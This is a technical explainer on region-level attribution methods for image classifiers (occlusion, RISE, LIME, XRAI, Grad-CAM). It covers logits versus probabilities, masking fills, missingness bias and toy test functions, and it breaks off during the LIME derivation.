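# Region-level explanations for image classifiers: how occlusion, LIME, XRAI and Grad-CAM score the parts of an image

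## Image classifiers, regions and importance scores

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "tennis ball". A region-level explanation divides the picture into parts and gives each part a score, called its attribution, for how much it mattered to one of those numbers. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap, a colour overlay in which warm areas have high scores. Engineers use these maps to debug a classifier or to check, for example, that it has not learned to recognise boats by the surrounding water.

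Four methods come up often. Occlusion hides one region at a time and records the change in the output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) hides many random combinations of regions and fits a linear formula to the results. XRAI adds up the scores of individual pixels within each segment of the image. Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) combines numbers from a layer inside the network.

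Such methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. Often the methods disagree because they measure different things, not because anyone has made a mistake.

### From pixels to feature maps

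Most of these methods were developed around convolutional networks. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one, which takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer slides 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the image in steps of two pixels. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels beneath it by its learned weights and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern. The layer then replaces negative sums with zero (the ReLU operation) and keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood (max pooling). The output is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers. Each grid is called a feature map, and each number in it is called an activation.

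Four more layers do much the same to the feature maps below them, and the last one ends with 256 maps of only 6 by 6 cells. These maps keep the layout of the picture, so the top left cell still depends on the top left of the image. When a map is stretched over the image, which is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square about 37 pixels wide, but pixels well outside that square also influence the cell. Higher layers respond to more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in layer 2, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole keyboards and dogs in layer 5. One layer 5 map responded to the grass behind the objects.

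After layer 5, the network flattens the 9,216 activations (6 × 6 × 256) into one vector. Fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, then reduce the vector to one number per class.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, the way a language model treats a word. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. An extra classification token collects the information that the final layer turns into class scores. The transformer's self-attention layers connect every token with every other, whereas a convolution mixes only neighbouring positions. A method that only hides parts of the input runs on a transformer unchanged, but one that reads a spatial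 grid from inside the network is harder to apply, because the content of a token deep in the network may have come from anywhere in the image.

### Logits, probabilities and gradients

The raw output for a class is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_c = exp(s_c) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Here s_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The class score is the number that an explanation is about. It can be a logit or a probability, and the choice changes the heatmap.

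Suppose a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, gives an image logits of 3 and 1, so the probability of "cat" is 0.88. If hiding a region raises the dog logit to 3 and leaves the cat logit at 3, the probability of "cat" drops to 0.5, although the evidence for a cat is as strong as before. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) points out that a class's probability may fall because there is less evidence for that class or more for a rival. A class's logit, unlike its probability, is not calculated from the other classes' logits.

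XRAI and Grad-CAM also need gradients. A gradient measures how fast the class score changes in response to a very small change in each input number. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which raising one pixel's red value from 232 to 233 lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. The gradient for that red value is then about −0.1 percentage points per step. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 such values, and back-propagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer from the output backwards) computes the gradients for all of them in a single backward pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the gradient w in a linear approximation, so that near the image I the score is roughly w·I + b. The same calculation also gives the gradient for the activations of any layer inside the network.

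A gradient approximates how the score changes only for images close to the original, and deleting a dog's head changes the image a lot. The gradient can be near zero even if the score would drop sharply when a large region is removed. A large gradient also does not show that a pixel supports the class. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the dog's pixels can have large gradients for "cat" because any change to the dog shifts the balance between the two classes.

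Researchers still disagree about whether to take gradients of logits or of probabilities. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, generally favour probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, even if that amount varies from image to image. Two training runs could therefore produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logit gradients, and so different heatmaps for what is in practice the same classifier.

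The trouble with probabilities is saturation. The derivative of p_c with respect to its own logit is p_c(1 − p_c), which is 0.25 when the probability is one half and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows both sides with Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network:

- In a photograph that the network labelled "axolotl" with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, the probability-based map failed to mark the animal and the logit-based map marked it.
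- In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit-based map for "tiger cat" lit up the boxer as well, and the probability-based map left the boxer out.

Lerma and Lucas make an exception for saturation. They suggest using logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for methods that add up gradients along a path of images, such as integrated gradients, which XRAI uses to score pixels. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports nearly the opposite from its tests, with Grad-CAM-type methods doing better on probabilities and path methods on logits. Lerma and Lucas argue mostly from the algebra, so these measurements deserve some weight, but one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule. In practice, the original papers on occlusion, LIME and XRAI use probabilities, while Grad-CAM normally uses the logit. Two published heatmaps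 can therefore differ simply because one explains a probability and the other a logit.

### Why regions, and which ones

Scoring regions instead of pixels gives people fewer scores to interpret. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, argue that nobody can make sense of a prediction from hundreds or thousands of separate contributions. Using regions also reduces computation for methods that hide parts of the image, because there are far fewer parts to hide. Finally, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019), in *XRAI*, found that integrated gradients gave unreliable values for single pixels, but that sums over object-sized areas were steadier.

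However, the summed score for a large region can hide small details, and some model behaviour does not depend on any particular region. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". The tint covers the whole image, so the presence or absence of a patch cannot explain the label.

The methods use four kinds of region:

- Sliding windows are squares of fixed size that move across the image in steps. Zeiler and Fergus used a grey square in this way for occlusion. The windows take no notice of what is in the picture, and neighbouring ones may overlap.
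- Superpixels are small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, which a segmentation algorithm finds. They fit together like the pieces of a jigsaw, so every pixel belongs to exactly one. LIME uses them.
- Overlapping segments come from running a segmentation algorithm several times, from fine to coarse. XRAI does this at six scales, so a bird's eye may lie in one segment, its head in a larger one and the whole bird in a third.
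- Feature-map cells are the squares of the grid inside a convolutional network, enlarged to the size of the image. Grad-CAM scores these. The architecture and the chosen layer fix their size, whatever the picture shows.

### What each method needs from the model

Occlusion and LIME only require the user to submit altered images and read the class score, so they work on any classifier, including one available only through a company's web interface. However, they have to run the model many times. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining one prediction of Inception, a large convolutional network of the time, took about ten minutes. The altered images also have regions missing, so they may be unlike anything the classifier saw in training.

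The standard form of XRAI needs gradients at the input, so the model must be differentiable and the user must be able to run back-propagation through it. The user does not need to know how the model's layers are arranged.

Grad-CAM needs activations and gradients from a layer inside the network, which the user must choose, but it takes very little computation. Cai ran it with ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The run took 30 minutes, or about 28 images a second, though on a newer graphics processor than any available to Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016. More access to the network changes what a method can measure, but does not make it more accurate. Grad-CAM scores the cells of a feature map, and it is an assumption that those scores carry over to the corresponding pixels.

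### Three readings of one heatmap

Readers may interpret a warm patch on a heatmap in at least three ways. They may think that the class score would fall if the patch were removed, that the warmth shows the patch's share of the credit for the score, or that the object is there.

The drop in score from removing a region differs from that region's share of the credit when regions interact. Shares of credit must add up to a total, such as the difference between the scores of the image and a blank one, but the drops from removing regions separately need not. Credit also depends on the reference input, which is what the image is compared with. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features to show that the same method divides the credit differently when the reference input changes, and that each division is correct for its own comparison.

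An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computed, whereas localisation is how well the heatmap overlaps the object named by the class. A faithful heatmap often overlaps the object, because classifiers often use the object. Simonyan and colleagues used gradient maps to locate objects, with passable results. Their method had an error of 46.4% on the 2013 ImageNet localisation task, against 29.9% for the winner, without any training on object positions. They had to use colour to extend the map outwards, because it might cover only the most distinctive part of the object.

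A faithful heatmap can score badly on localisation when the classifier uses the wrong evidence. Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so a faithful heatmap for it marks the snow rather than the animal. When a prediction is wrong, the predicted object may not be in the image. In one of Cai's examples, ResNet-18 took a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and Grad-CAM highlighted the tail. There was no hammerhead to locate, but it still makes sense to ask what led the network to that label. Cai complains that work on several successors of Grad-CAM confuses skill at localisation with explanation.

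This confusion also affects users. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether people will think they can tap a given element on a phone screen. Its XRAI heatmap for a button may highlight the text beside the button. The highlight means that the model would probably stop classing the button as tappable if the text were removed, not that the text itself is tappable.

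### Two test functions

Nobody knows the right attributions for a real network in advance, so it helps to use a classifier simple enough to write as a formula. Suppose an image has three regions, and let each of z1, z2 and z3 be 1 if its region is present and 0 if it is removed. Two functions of these variables can stand in for the score for the class "dog".

Suppose region 1 of an image contains a dog's head, region 2 its body and region 3 a patch of lawn. An imaginary classifier outputs 1 only when the head and body are both visible. We call this the both-needed function and write it as z1·z2, where z1 and z2 are each 1 if that region is visible and 0 if it is hidden.

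The either-enough function is z1 + z2 − z1·z2. Here regions 1 and 2 each contain a whole dog, and region 3 is again lawn. One dog is enough for a score of 1, and subtracting z1·z2 keeps the score at 1 when both dogs are present.

| Regions present (with or without region 3) | Both-needed | Either-enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| only 1 | 0 | 1 |
| only 2 | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

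The functions agree on the full image and on the empty one, and differ only when exactly one of the two important regions is left. Removing regions from one function behaves like restoring regions to the other. Both formulas also accept values between 0 and 1, which represent partly faded regions. Gradient methods need these values.

Real pictures come close to both cases. Kapishnikov and colleagues use a photograph of two goldfinches, where either bird might be enough to support the label. Satellite images are a stronger example because a land-cover class such as forest can fill much of the frame. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) shows an example in which hiding part of such an image does not lower the score, because much of the same class is still visible. The paper contrasts this with ordinary photographs, where distinctive features such as a silhouette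 or a particular body part often appear only once.

In both functions, region 3 should score zero because it never changes the output, and regions 1 and 2 should have equal scores because they play identical roles. It is much less obvious how large those equal scores should be, and the methods give different values.

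## Occlusion: the change in score when a region is hidden

Occlusion sensitivity scores a region by hiding it and running the classifier again. The region's attribution is the fall in the class score:

attribution = f(x) − f(x′)

Here f is the class score, x is the original image and x′ is the same image with the region hidden. A positive attribution means the region supported the class. A negative one means the score rose when the region was hidden, so the region counted against the class.

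### Sliding a window across the image

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the whole image and note the class score.
2. Place a square window in the top left corner and replace the pixels under it with a fill, such as plain grey.
3. Run the classifier on the altered image and subtract the new score from the original one.
4. Put the pixels back, move the window along by a fixed number of pixels (the stride) and repeat until the windows have covered the image.
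5. Give each pixel the average of the drops from all the windows that covered it.

Some versions skip the averaging. Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, assign each drop to the pixel at the centre of the window.

The window size and the stride determine how many times the classifier must run. A 32-pixel window moving 16 pixels at a time fits into (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image. The classifier therefore runs on 13 × 13 = 169 altered images and once on the original. Away from the border, every pixel lies under four windows. All the pixels in one 16 by 16 block lie under the same windows and get the same score, so the heatmap cannot show detail smaller than a block.

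A smaller stride gives a finer map but requires more runs of the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used a 29-pixel window with a stride of 3, which needs 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs. Hsu and Li moved their window one pixel at a time, which would take 50,176 runs with a window centred on every pixel of a 224 by 224 image.

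### The Pomeranian and the tennis ball

Zeiler and Fergus tested whether their network found the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square over three photographs and, for each photograph, mapped the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at every position of the square.

One photograph showed a Pomeranian with a ball. For most positions of the square, the network's top label was still "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The label map therefore shows that the prediction switched to another object in the picture. The probability map alone can't show this, because the probability could also drop if the network no longer recognised anything.

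They also recorded the activity of the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to the intact image. In a photograph of a car, this map responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square hid a wheel. In a picture of a dog with several people, the strongest map responded to the faces, but the class probability depended on the dog. A strong activation inside the network is therefore poor evidence that the activation matters to a particular class. Occlusion avoids this problem because it measures the output directly.

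Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network does locate objects. Three photographs are enough to show that it sometimes does, but not how often.

In a related experiment, they hid the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and checked whether the activations changed in the same direction each time. On their measure of disagreement, layer 5 scored between 0.067 and 0.079 for the eyes and nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen patches. The network seemed to represent a left eye somewhat similarly across pictures. By layer 7, the difference between face parts and random patches had almost disappeared.

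### Occlusion on the two test functions

For the both-needed function, z1·z2, the full image scores 1. Hiding region 1 (the head) lowers the score to 0, so region 1 gets an attribution of 1. Region 2 (the body) also gets 1, and region 3 (the lawn) gets 0. The attributions add up to 2, twice the full image's score, because hiding either the head or the body removes the whole score and occlusion counts that loss once for each of them.

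For the either-enough function, z1 + z2 − z1·z2, hiding one dog doesn't change the score because the other dog is still visible. The attributions are (0, 0, 0), which produce the same blank heatmap as a classifier whose score doesn't depend on the image.

A larger window changes these values. Suppose regions 1, 2 and 3 lie side by side in that order, and each region's value is the average score drop over the windows that cover it.

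| Window covers | Both-needed | Either-enough |
|---|---|---|
| one region | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| two neighbouring regions | (1, 1, 1) | (1, ½, 0) |
| all three regions | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

With the two-region window, the lawn in the both-needed picture scores 1, because the only window that covers it also hides the dog's body. In the either-enough picture, one window hides both dogs and lowers the classifier's score by 1. The other hides the second dog and the lawn and leaves the score unchanged. The first dog therefore gets 1 and the second gets ½, although they play identical roles. A large window can detect redundant evidence if it hides every copy at once, but it also raises the scores of regions next to the evidence.

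Hsu and Li measured how often occlusion misses redundant evidence in practice. They trained VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, to recognise landforms such as volcanoes and craters, and 73 of their images contained several objects of the same class. Occlusion marked more than one of the objects in 30% of these images, compared with 71% for Grad-CAM and 79% for integrated gradients. The gap was just as wide for single objects with several distinctive parts, such as a river with many bends. In their volcano example, occlusion marked only one of several volcanoes. This is a milder case than the either-enough function, because hiding that volcano did lower the score.

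These percentages measure how often a map met the researchers' goal of marking every volcano, which is not always the right goal. If hiding any single volcano would barely change the score, occlusion correctly gives each one a low attribution, but that result is misleading for someone who wants to know what the network recognised.

The size of the window also matters on ordinary photographs. In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) were surprised to find that replacing a single pixel had a measurable effect, but it was hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against it. Larger windows gave smoother, more readable maps until the maps became blurred, and the researchers settled on a window size of 10 pixels. Agarwal and Nguyen tried five sizes from 5 to 53 pixels on 1,000 images and found that the heatmaps for the same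 image were inconsistent across sizes.

### Grey, black, noise and blur

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so occlusion has to replace the pixels in the hidden region with other values. The attribution depends on the replacement values.

Grey is the traditional fill, usually the average colour of the training images. Many networks subtract this average from their input, so the grey becomes zeros, which add nothing to a weighted sum. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) argue in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this doesn't make grey neutral if the network adds constants to its sums, as most do, or if the fill covers only part of the image. A grey square in a photograph also has four sharp edges, and convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges.

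In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) found that the colour of the box used to hide a region affected which features appeared important. Their software therefore lets the user choose a colour or fill the box with random pixel values, which are less likely than a solid colour to look like a new object.

A black mask can be worse than a grey one because it may resemble something real. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered the main object in each photograph with a mask of exactly its shape. When they blacked out a prairie grouse, ResNet-50 often answered "black grouse". But a black or grey patch in the shape of sunglasses still helped the network give the right answer, so occlusion makes the hidden sunglasses look unimportant.

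Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves colours and rough shapes. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs completely, and their classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32. A region can therefore get a low attribution because the network recognises the blurred version.

They also cut the bird out of 1,000 bird photographs, filled the gap in four ways and counted how often the Inception network still named the bird correctly:

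| Fill | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| background painted in by a generative model | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

A low score shows that the network can no longer identify the bird, but not why. Noise may have produced the lowest score because it removed the bird most thoroughly, or because it also disrupted how the network processed the background.

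### Sampled and generated content

Zintgraf and colleagues start from a definition of what it means for a region to be unknown. A viewer who cannot see part of a picture can still guess what might be there. The score without the region should therefore be an average over everything that could fill it, weighted by how likely each possibility is:

p(c | x without r) = Σ_v p(v | x without r) · p(c | x with v in place of r)

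Here c is the class, r is the hidden region and v is one possible content for it. The sum has too many terms to compute, so their method, prediction difference analysis, estimates it from ten samples for each window. The simpler version takes the samples from the same position in other photographs. The better version draws values that fit the pixels around the window. In their experiments with this version, they used a 10 by 10 window inside a 14 by 14 patch and assumed that the pixel values follow a multivariate normal distribution.

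Sampling from the surroundings produced maps that were more concentrated on the object. It also changed what the attribution means, because to score highly a region now needs both to affect the class and to be hard to guess from its neighbours. Even if a network relies on a patch of uniform blue sky, the patch will get an attribution near zero, because the samples will contain more blue sky and the class score will hardly move.

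Prediction difference analysis also measures the drop on a different scale, as the change in the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). This keeps small changes near certainty visible. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.98 roughly halves the odds, from 99 to 49, and counts as about 1 bit of evidence, while a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 counts as only 0.06 bits.

This method requires a lot of computation. On a 224-pixel image, a 10-pixel window that moves one pixel at a time has 215 × 215 = 46,225 positions, so taking ten samples at each position requires 462,250 runs of the classifier. Zintgraf and colleagues reported 20 to 70 minutes per image, depending on the network.

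A generative model can produce a more convincing fill by completing the missing part of a picture from what remains. A model used this way is called an inpainter. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) compared six fills in a method that looks for a small part of the image that is enough to support the class. On 1,971 images, the strongest inpainter left the smallest share of the marked area outside the box around the object. This measure counts marks outside the box as errors, which is usually reasonable but would be wrong if the classifier really did use the background.

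Agarwal and Nguyen tested sliding windows more directly by moving a 53-pixel window over 1,000 photographs and looking only at positions where it lay outside the object's bounding box. A grey window changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, while an inpainted one, which looks more natural, changed it by 0.04, less than half as much. This explains why heatmaps made with grey windows often show a large warm area around an object.

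Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that if the window hides a dog's snout, an inpainter will most likely fill the gap with another snout, so the score stays high and the snout looks unimportant. An inpainter can also fail when too much of the image is missing. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept only the bird and used an inpainter to fill in the background, it added feathers and beaks. With inpainting, the heatmap depends on both the classifier and the inpainter, and a mistake in either one can change it.

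Researchers still use inpainting where realism matters. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical studies that remove tumours from scans or replace lesions with healthy tissue to see what the model would have predicted if the patient had been healthy. Covering the region with a grey square gives a result that is harder to interpret, because the edited scan doesn't represent a realistic patient.

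### Missingness bias

A photograph with squares cut out is usually unlike the training images, so a network may treat the fill as something to classify. Chang and colleagues add that 999 ImageNet classes are wrong for any given image, so a strange fill could shift the prediction toward many other classes. The score may therefore drop because of the fill rather than the loss of what it covered.

Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. With half of the patches blacked out, ResNet-50 gave a few answers unrelated to the photographs far too often, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", which fit the pattern of black squares fairly well. Many predictions changed even when the researchers blacked out the least noticeable patches first. Once a quarter of the image was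 hidden, the new answers mostly had little to do with the original one.

Using the average colour or random colours did little to reduce the bias. Blurring reduced it but also let information through. Very large patches caused less bias than small ones.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found even clearer evidence that the pattern of blacked-out patches itself lowers accuracy. ResNet-50's accuracy fell more when they blacked out patches at random than when they blacked out the most important patches first. Important patches tend to lie next to each other and form one dark area, whereas random patches form a maze-like pattern.

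These experiments remove much more of the image than ordinary occlusion does. One 32-pixel window hides about 2% of a 224-pixel image, and a single hidden square does not make the image look like a crossword. The bias is therefore likely to be smaller for a single sliding window, but Agarwal and Nguyen's result for windows outside the object shows that it is still present. It should matter more for methods that hide many regions at once, such as LIME.

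### Removing patches without filling them

Vision transformers don't need a fill for the hidden region, because their attention layers can work with any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the hidden patches before the first attention layer. Each remaining token still carried the position of its patch in the image.

With this change, a small vision transformer kept most of its predictions even when large parts of the image were missing. When a prediction changed, the new label was usually related to the old one. Part of the improvement came from the architecture, since blacking out pixels also did less harm to the transformer than to ResNet-50, but deleting the tokens did even less. If a region covers only part of a patch, the whole token must still be deleted, which removes slightly more than the region.

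Balasubramanian and Feizi built something similar for convolutional networks. Their method, layer masking, tracks which positions at each layer depend on visible pixels. Just outside the visible area, it fills in the average of the neighbouring visible values so that the filters do not meet a sharp edge. The final averaging step ignores the hidden positions. They removed random patches from ResNet-50's input and averaged its accuracy over removal levels from none of the image to all of it. Average accuracy was 18% with black patches, 24% with grey ones and 58% with layer masking.

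Another option is to train the network on images with missing patches. Jain and colleagues did this with half of the patches removed, and much of ResNet-50's bias went away. However, this produces a new network, and an explanation of its predictions may not apply to the old one.

A correction that needs less compute adjusts only the model's output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a vision transformer that detects brain tumours in scans. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of a scan, the model's prediction could change from "tumour" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear formula, Wz + b, to its logits z. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked scan matches the model's prediction for the intact scan.

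In tests on medical data, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or a modified transformer did. This makes it useful to people who can see a model's logits but cannot change the model. When used for explanation, though, it may hide some real losses of evidence along with the false ones, because its target is always the answer for the intact scan, even when the mask covers the tumour.

### RISE: hiding many places at once

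Better fills do nothing for redundant evidence, because a single window still hides only one of the two dogs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, hide about half of the picture at a time, in thousands of random patterns. The score of a location is the average class score over the patterns that leave it visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here, I is the image, M is a random mask, λ is a location and ⊙ means that each pixel is multiplied by the mask's value there. In practice, RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) adds up the masks, each weighted by the class score of the masked image, and divides the sum by the number of masks and by their average value.

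RISE makes each mask from a grid of 7 by 7 cells, setting each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, blending smoothly between neighbouring cells, and cuts out a 224 by 224 piece at a random offset. Because of the blending, most masks dim parts of the image gradually. The random offset keeps the cells from always falling in the same places. The coarse grid limits the number of possible patterns to 2⁴⁹ before the shift, far fewer than if every pixel could be on or off separately. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that a pixel's score is exactly the average prediction when that pixel is included, but only if the blending is ignored.

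RISE changes the scores for the test functions. Suppose each region is visible with probability ½. In the both-needed picture, a mask that shows the head (region 1) gives a score of 1 only if it also shows the body (region 2), so each of these regions gets ½. The lawn makes no difference, so it gets the average over all masks, which is ¼, and the result is (½, ½, ¼). In the either-enough picture, any mask that shows region 1 or region 2 gives a score of 1, so the result is (1, 1, ¾).

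Both dogs appear on the map again, which fixes occlusion's most serious failure. But the lawn no longer scores zero, so a RISE score means little until the reader compares it with the average score over all masks. Subtracting that average gives (¼, ¼, 0) for both functions, so RISE then scores two parts that are both needed the same as two parts that can replace each other.

This result depends on how much the masks hide. If each region is visible with probability 0.9, the important regions score 0.09 above the average in the picture where both regions are needed, but only 0.01 above it in the picture where either is enough. Redundant regions move back toward the average as the masks hide less, because the masks then rarely hide both dogs at once.

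Petsiuk and colleagues used the method to find out why ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

RISE needs many more runs than a sliding window. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, while the sliding window in their comparison, 64 pixels wide with a stride of 8, takes 441 runs. RISE did better than the window in tests that delete or restore pixels in order of importance. However, its masks hide much more of the image than a single window does, so the masked images are less like the network's training data. The masks' soft edges and large cells should limit the resulting bias, but the comparison does not measure that bias.

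Random masks also make the map noisy. If 2,000 masks leave a region visible, the standard error of the region's average score is at most about 0.011 for scores between 0 and 1. With 16 such masks it can reach 0.125, which is half the difference between dog and lawn in the test functions. Real differences are often smaller. Petsiuk and colleagues report that some of their maps contain background noise, especially when objects differ in size.

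*GeoXplain* (2026) measured this effect on weather-forecasting models. Two independent RISE maps of the same prediction had an average correlation of only 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024, so even a thousand runs left visible differences. The test covered just nine cases, and image classifiers may need a different number of masks.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for medical images, likewise says that RISE typically needs thousands of masks. It describes a variant for vision transformers, Transformer Input Sampling, which samples tokens instead of pixels. It also advises researchers to report the number, size and stride of their masks, because without these settings readers cannot tell how much of a heatmap is due to chance.

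## LIME: a linear model fitted to random removals

LIME hides random combinations of regions, as RISE does, but fits a linear formula to the class scores instead of averaging them. The formula has one coefficient for each superpixel, which serves as that superpixel's attribution. Researchers call this formula a surrogate model because it approximates the classifier on altered versions of one image.

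### From superpixels to coefficients

The software that people run today differs in some details from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out the image version with its default settings:

1. Divide the image into superpixels with the quickshift algorithm, which groups pixels that are close in both colour and position. Photographs from an ImageNet competition gave about 60 superpixels on average.
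2. Make 1,000 altered copies of the image. For each copy, toss a fair coin for every superpixel to decide whether to keep it or remove it.
3. Fill each removed superpixel with its own average colour.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and record the class score.
5. Give each copy a weight, which is larger when fewer superpixels are missing.
6. Fit the linear formula to the scores by weighted ridge regression.
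7. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually the top five.

Ribeiro and colleagues painted removed superpixels grey. They used Lasso to select a few useful superpixels before calculating the coefficients.

A list of ones and zeros, z, describes each copy, with z_j = 1 if superpixel j is present. The weight of a copy is

π(z) = exp( −D² / (2ν²) ), where D = 1 − √(1 − s/d)

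Here d is the number of superpixels, s is the number removed, and D is the cosine distance between z and a list of ones, which represents the intact image. The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls as more of the image is removed. At the default ν of 0.25, the weight is 0.98 for a copy missing a tenth of its superpixels, 0.50 for one missing half, and 0.02 for one missing nine tenths.

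The regression then chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ_i π(z_i) · (y_i − β_0 − Σ_j β_j z_ij)² + λ Σ_j β_j²

where y_i is the class score of copy i. The first part adds up the squared errors of the linear formula, each multiplied by the weight of its copy. The second part is the ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. With λ = 1, 1,000 copies and fewer than 100 coefficients, the penalty has little effect.

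Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on a photograph that Inception labelled "electric guitar" (probability 0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They fitted a separate regression for each label. The guitar was acoustic, and the map for "electric guitar" marked the fretboard, which suggests why the network confused the two instruments.

The weights are meant to keep the explanation local, so that it describes the classifier's behaviour near the original image. They can do little when each superpixel has an even chance of being removed, because few copies are close to the original. If an image has 60 superpixels, about 95% of the copies lose between 23 and 37 of them, and only about 7 in 1,000 keep two thirds or more. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, object that weighting cannot make an explanation local when the samples lie far from the image. The sampling in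 the original LIME paper produced more nearly intact copies, because it drew the number of superpixels to keep at random, with every number equally likely.

A LIME map therefore mostly describes how the classifier responds to pictures with half their content missing, and that response includes any missingness bias.

### The assumption of separate effects

LIME assumes that the class score near the image is close to a sum of separate effects, one for each region:

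f(z) ≈ β_0 + β_1 z_1 + β_2 z_2 + … + β_d z_d

If this were exactly true, hiding a region would change the score by the same amount whatever else was visible. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, give an example where it is far from true. They divided a photograph of a husky into 11 segments, and the Inception v3 network labelled the whole picture "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. LIME gave the two most important segments coefficients of about 0.4 and 0.3. When only the first was visible, the probability was 77%. Restoring the second raised it to 81%, a gain of 4 percentage points, but the formula predicts a gain of about 30.

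Ribeiro and colleagues accept that no linear formula will be faithful if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the image. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user. The heatmap itself does not show the fit. The usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the scores that the formula reproduces, which is 1 for a perfect fit. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), Telnoff, Boros and colleagues used LIME to explain a ResNet-50 that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and forms. The average R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.57 depending on how they divided the page, so the formula often missed more than half of the variation.

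Even when the fit is poor, the coefficients have a definite meaning. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. The proof doesn't help choose how many copies to make, because the number that guarantees a given accuracy grows with d⁷ · e^(4/ν²). The exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷ at the default bandwidth. Far fewer copies are enough in practice.

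The fixed values are easiest to understand when the bandwidth is very large, so that every copy has the same weight. The coefficient of region j is then

β_j = 2 ( E[f | region j present] − E[f] )

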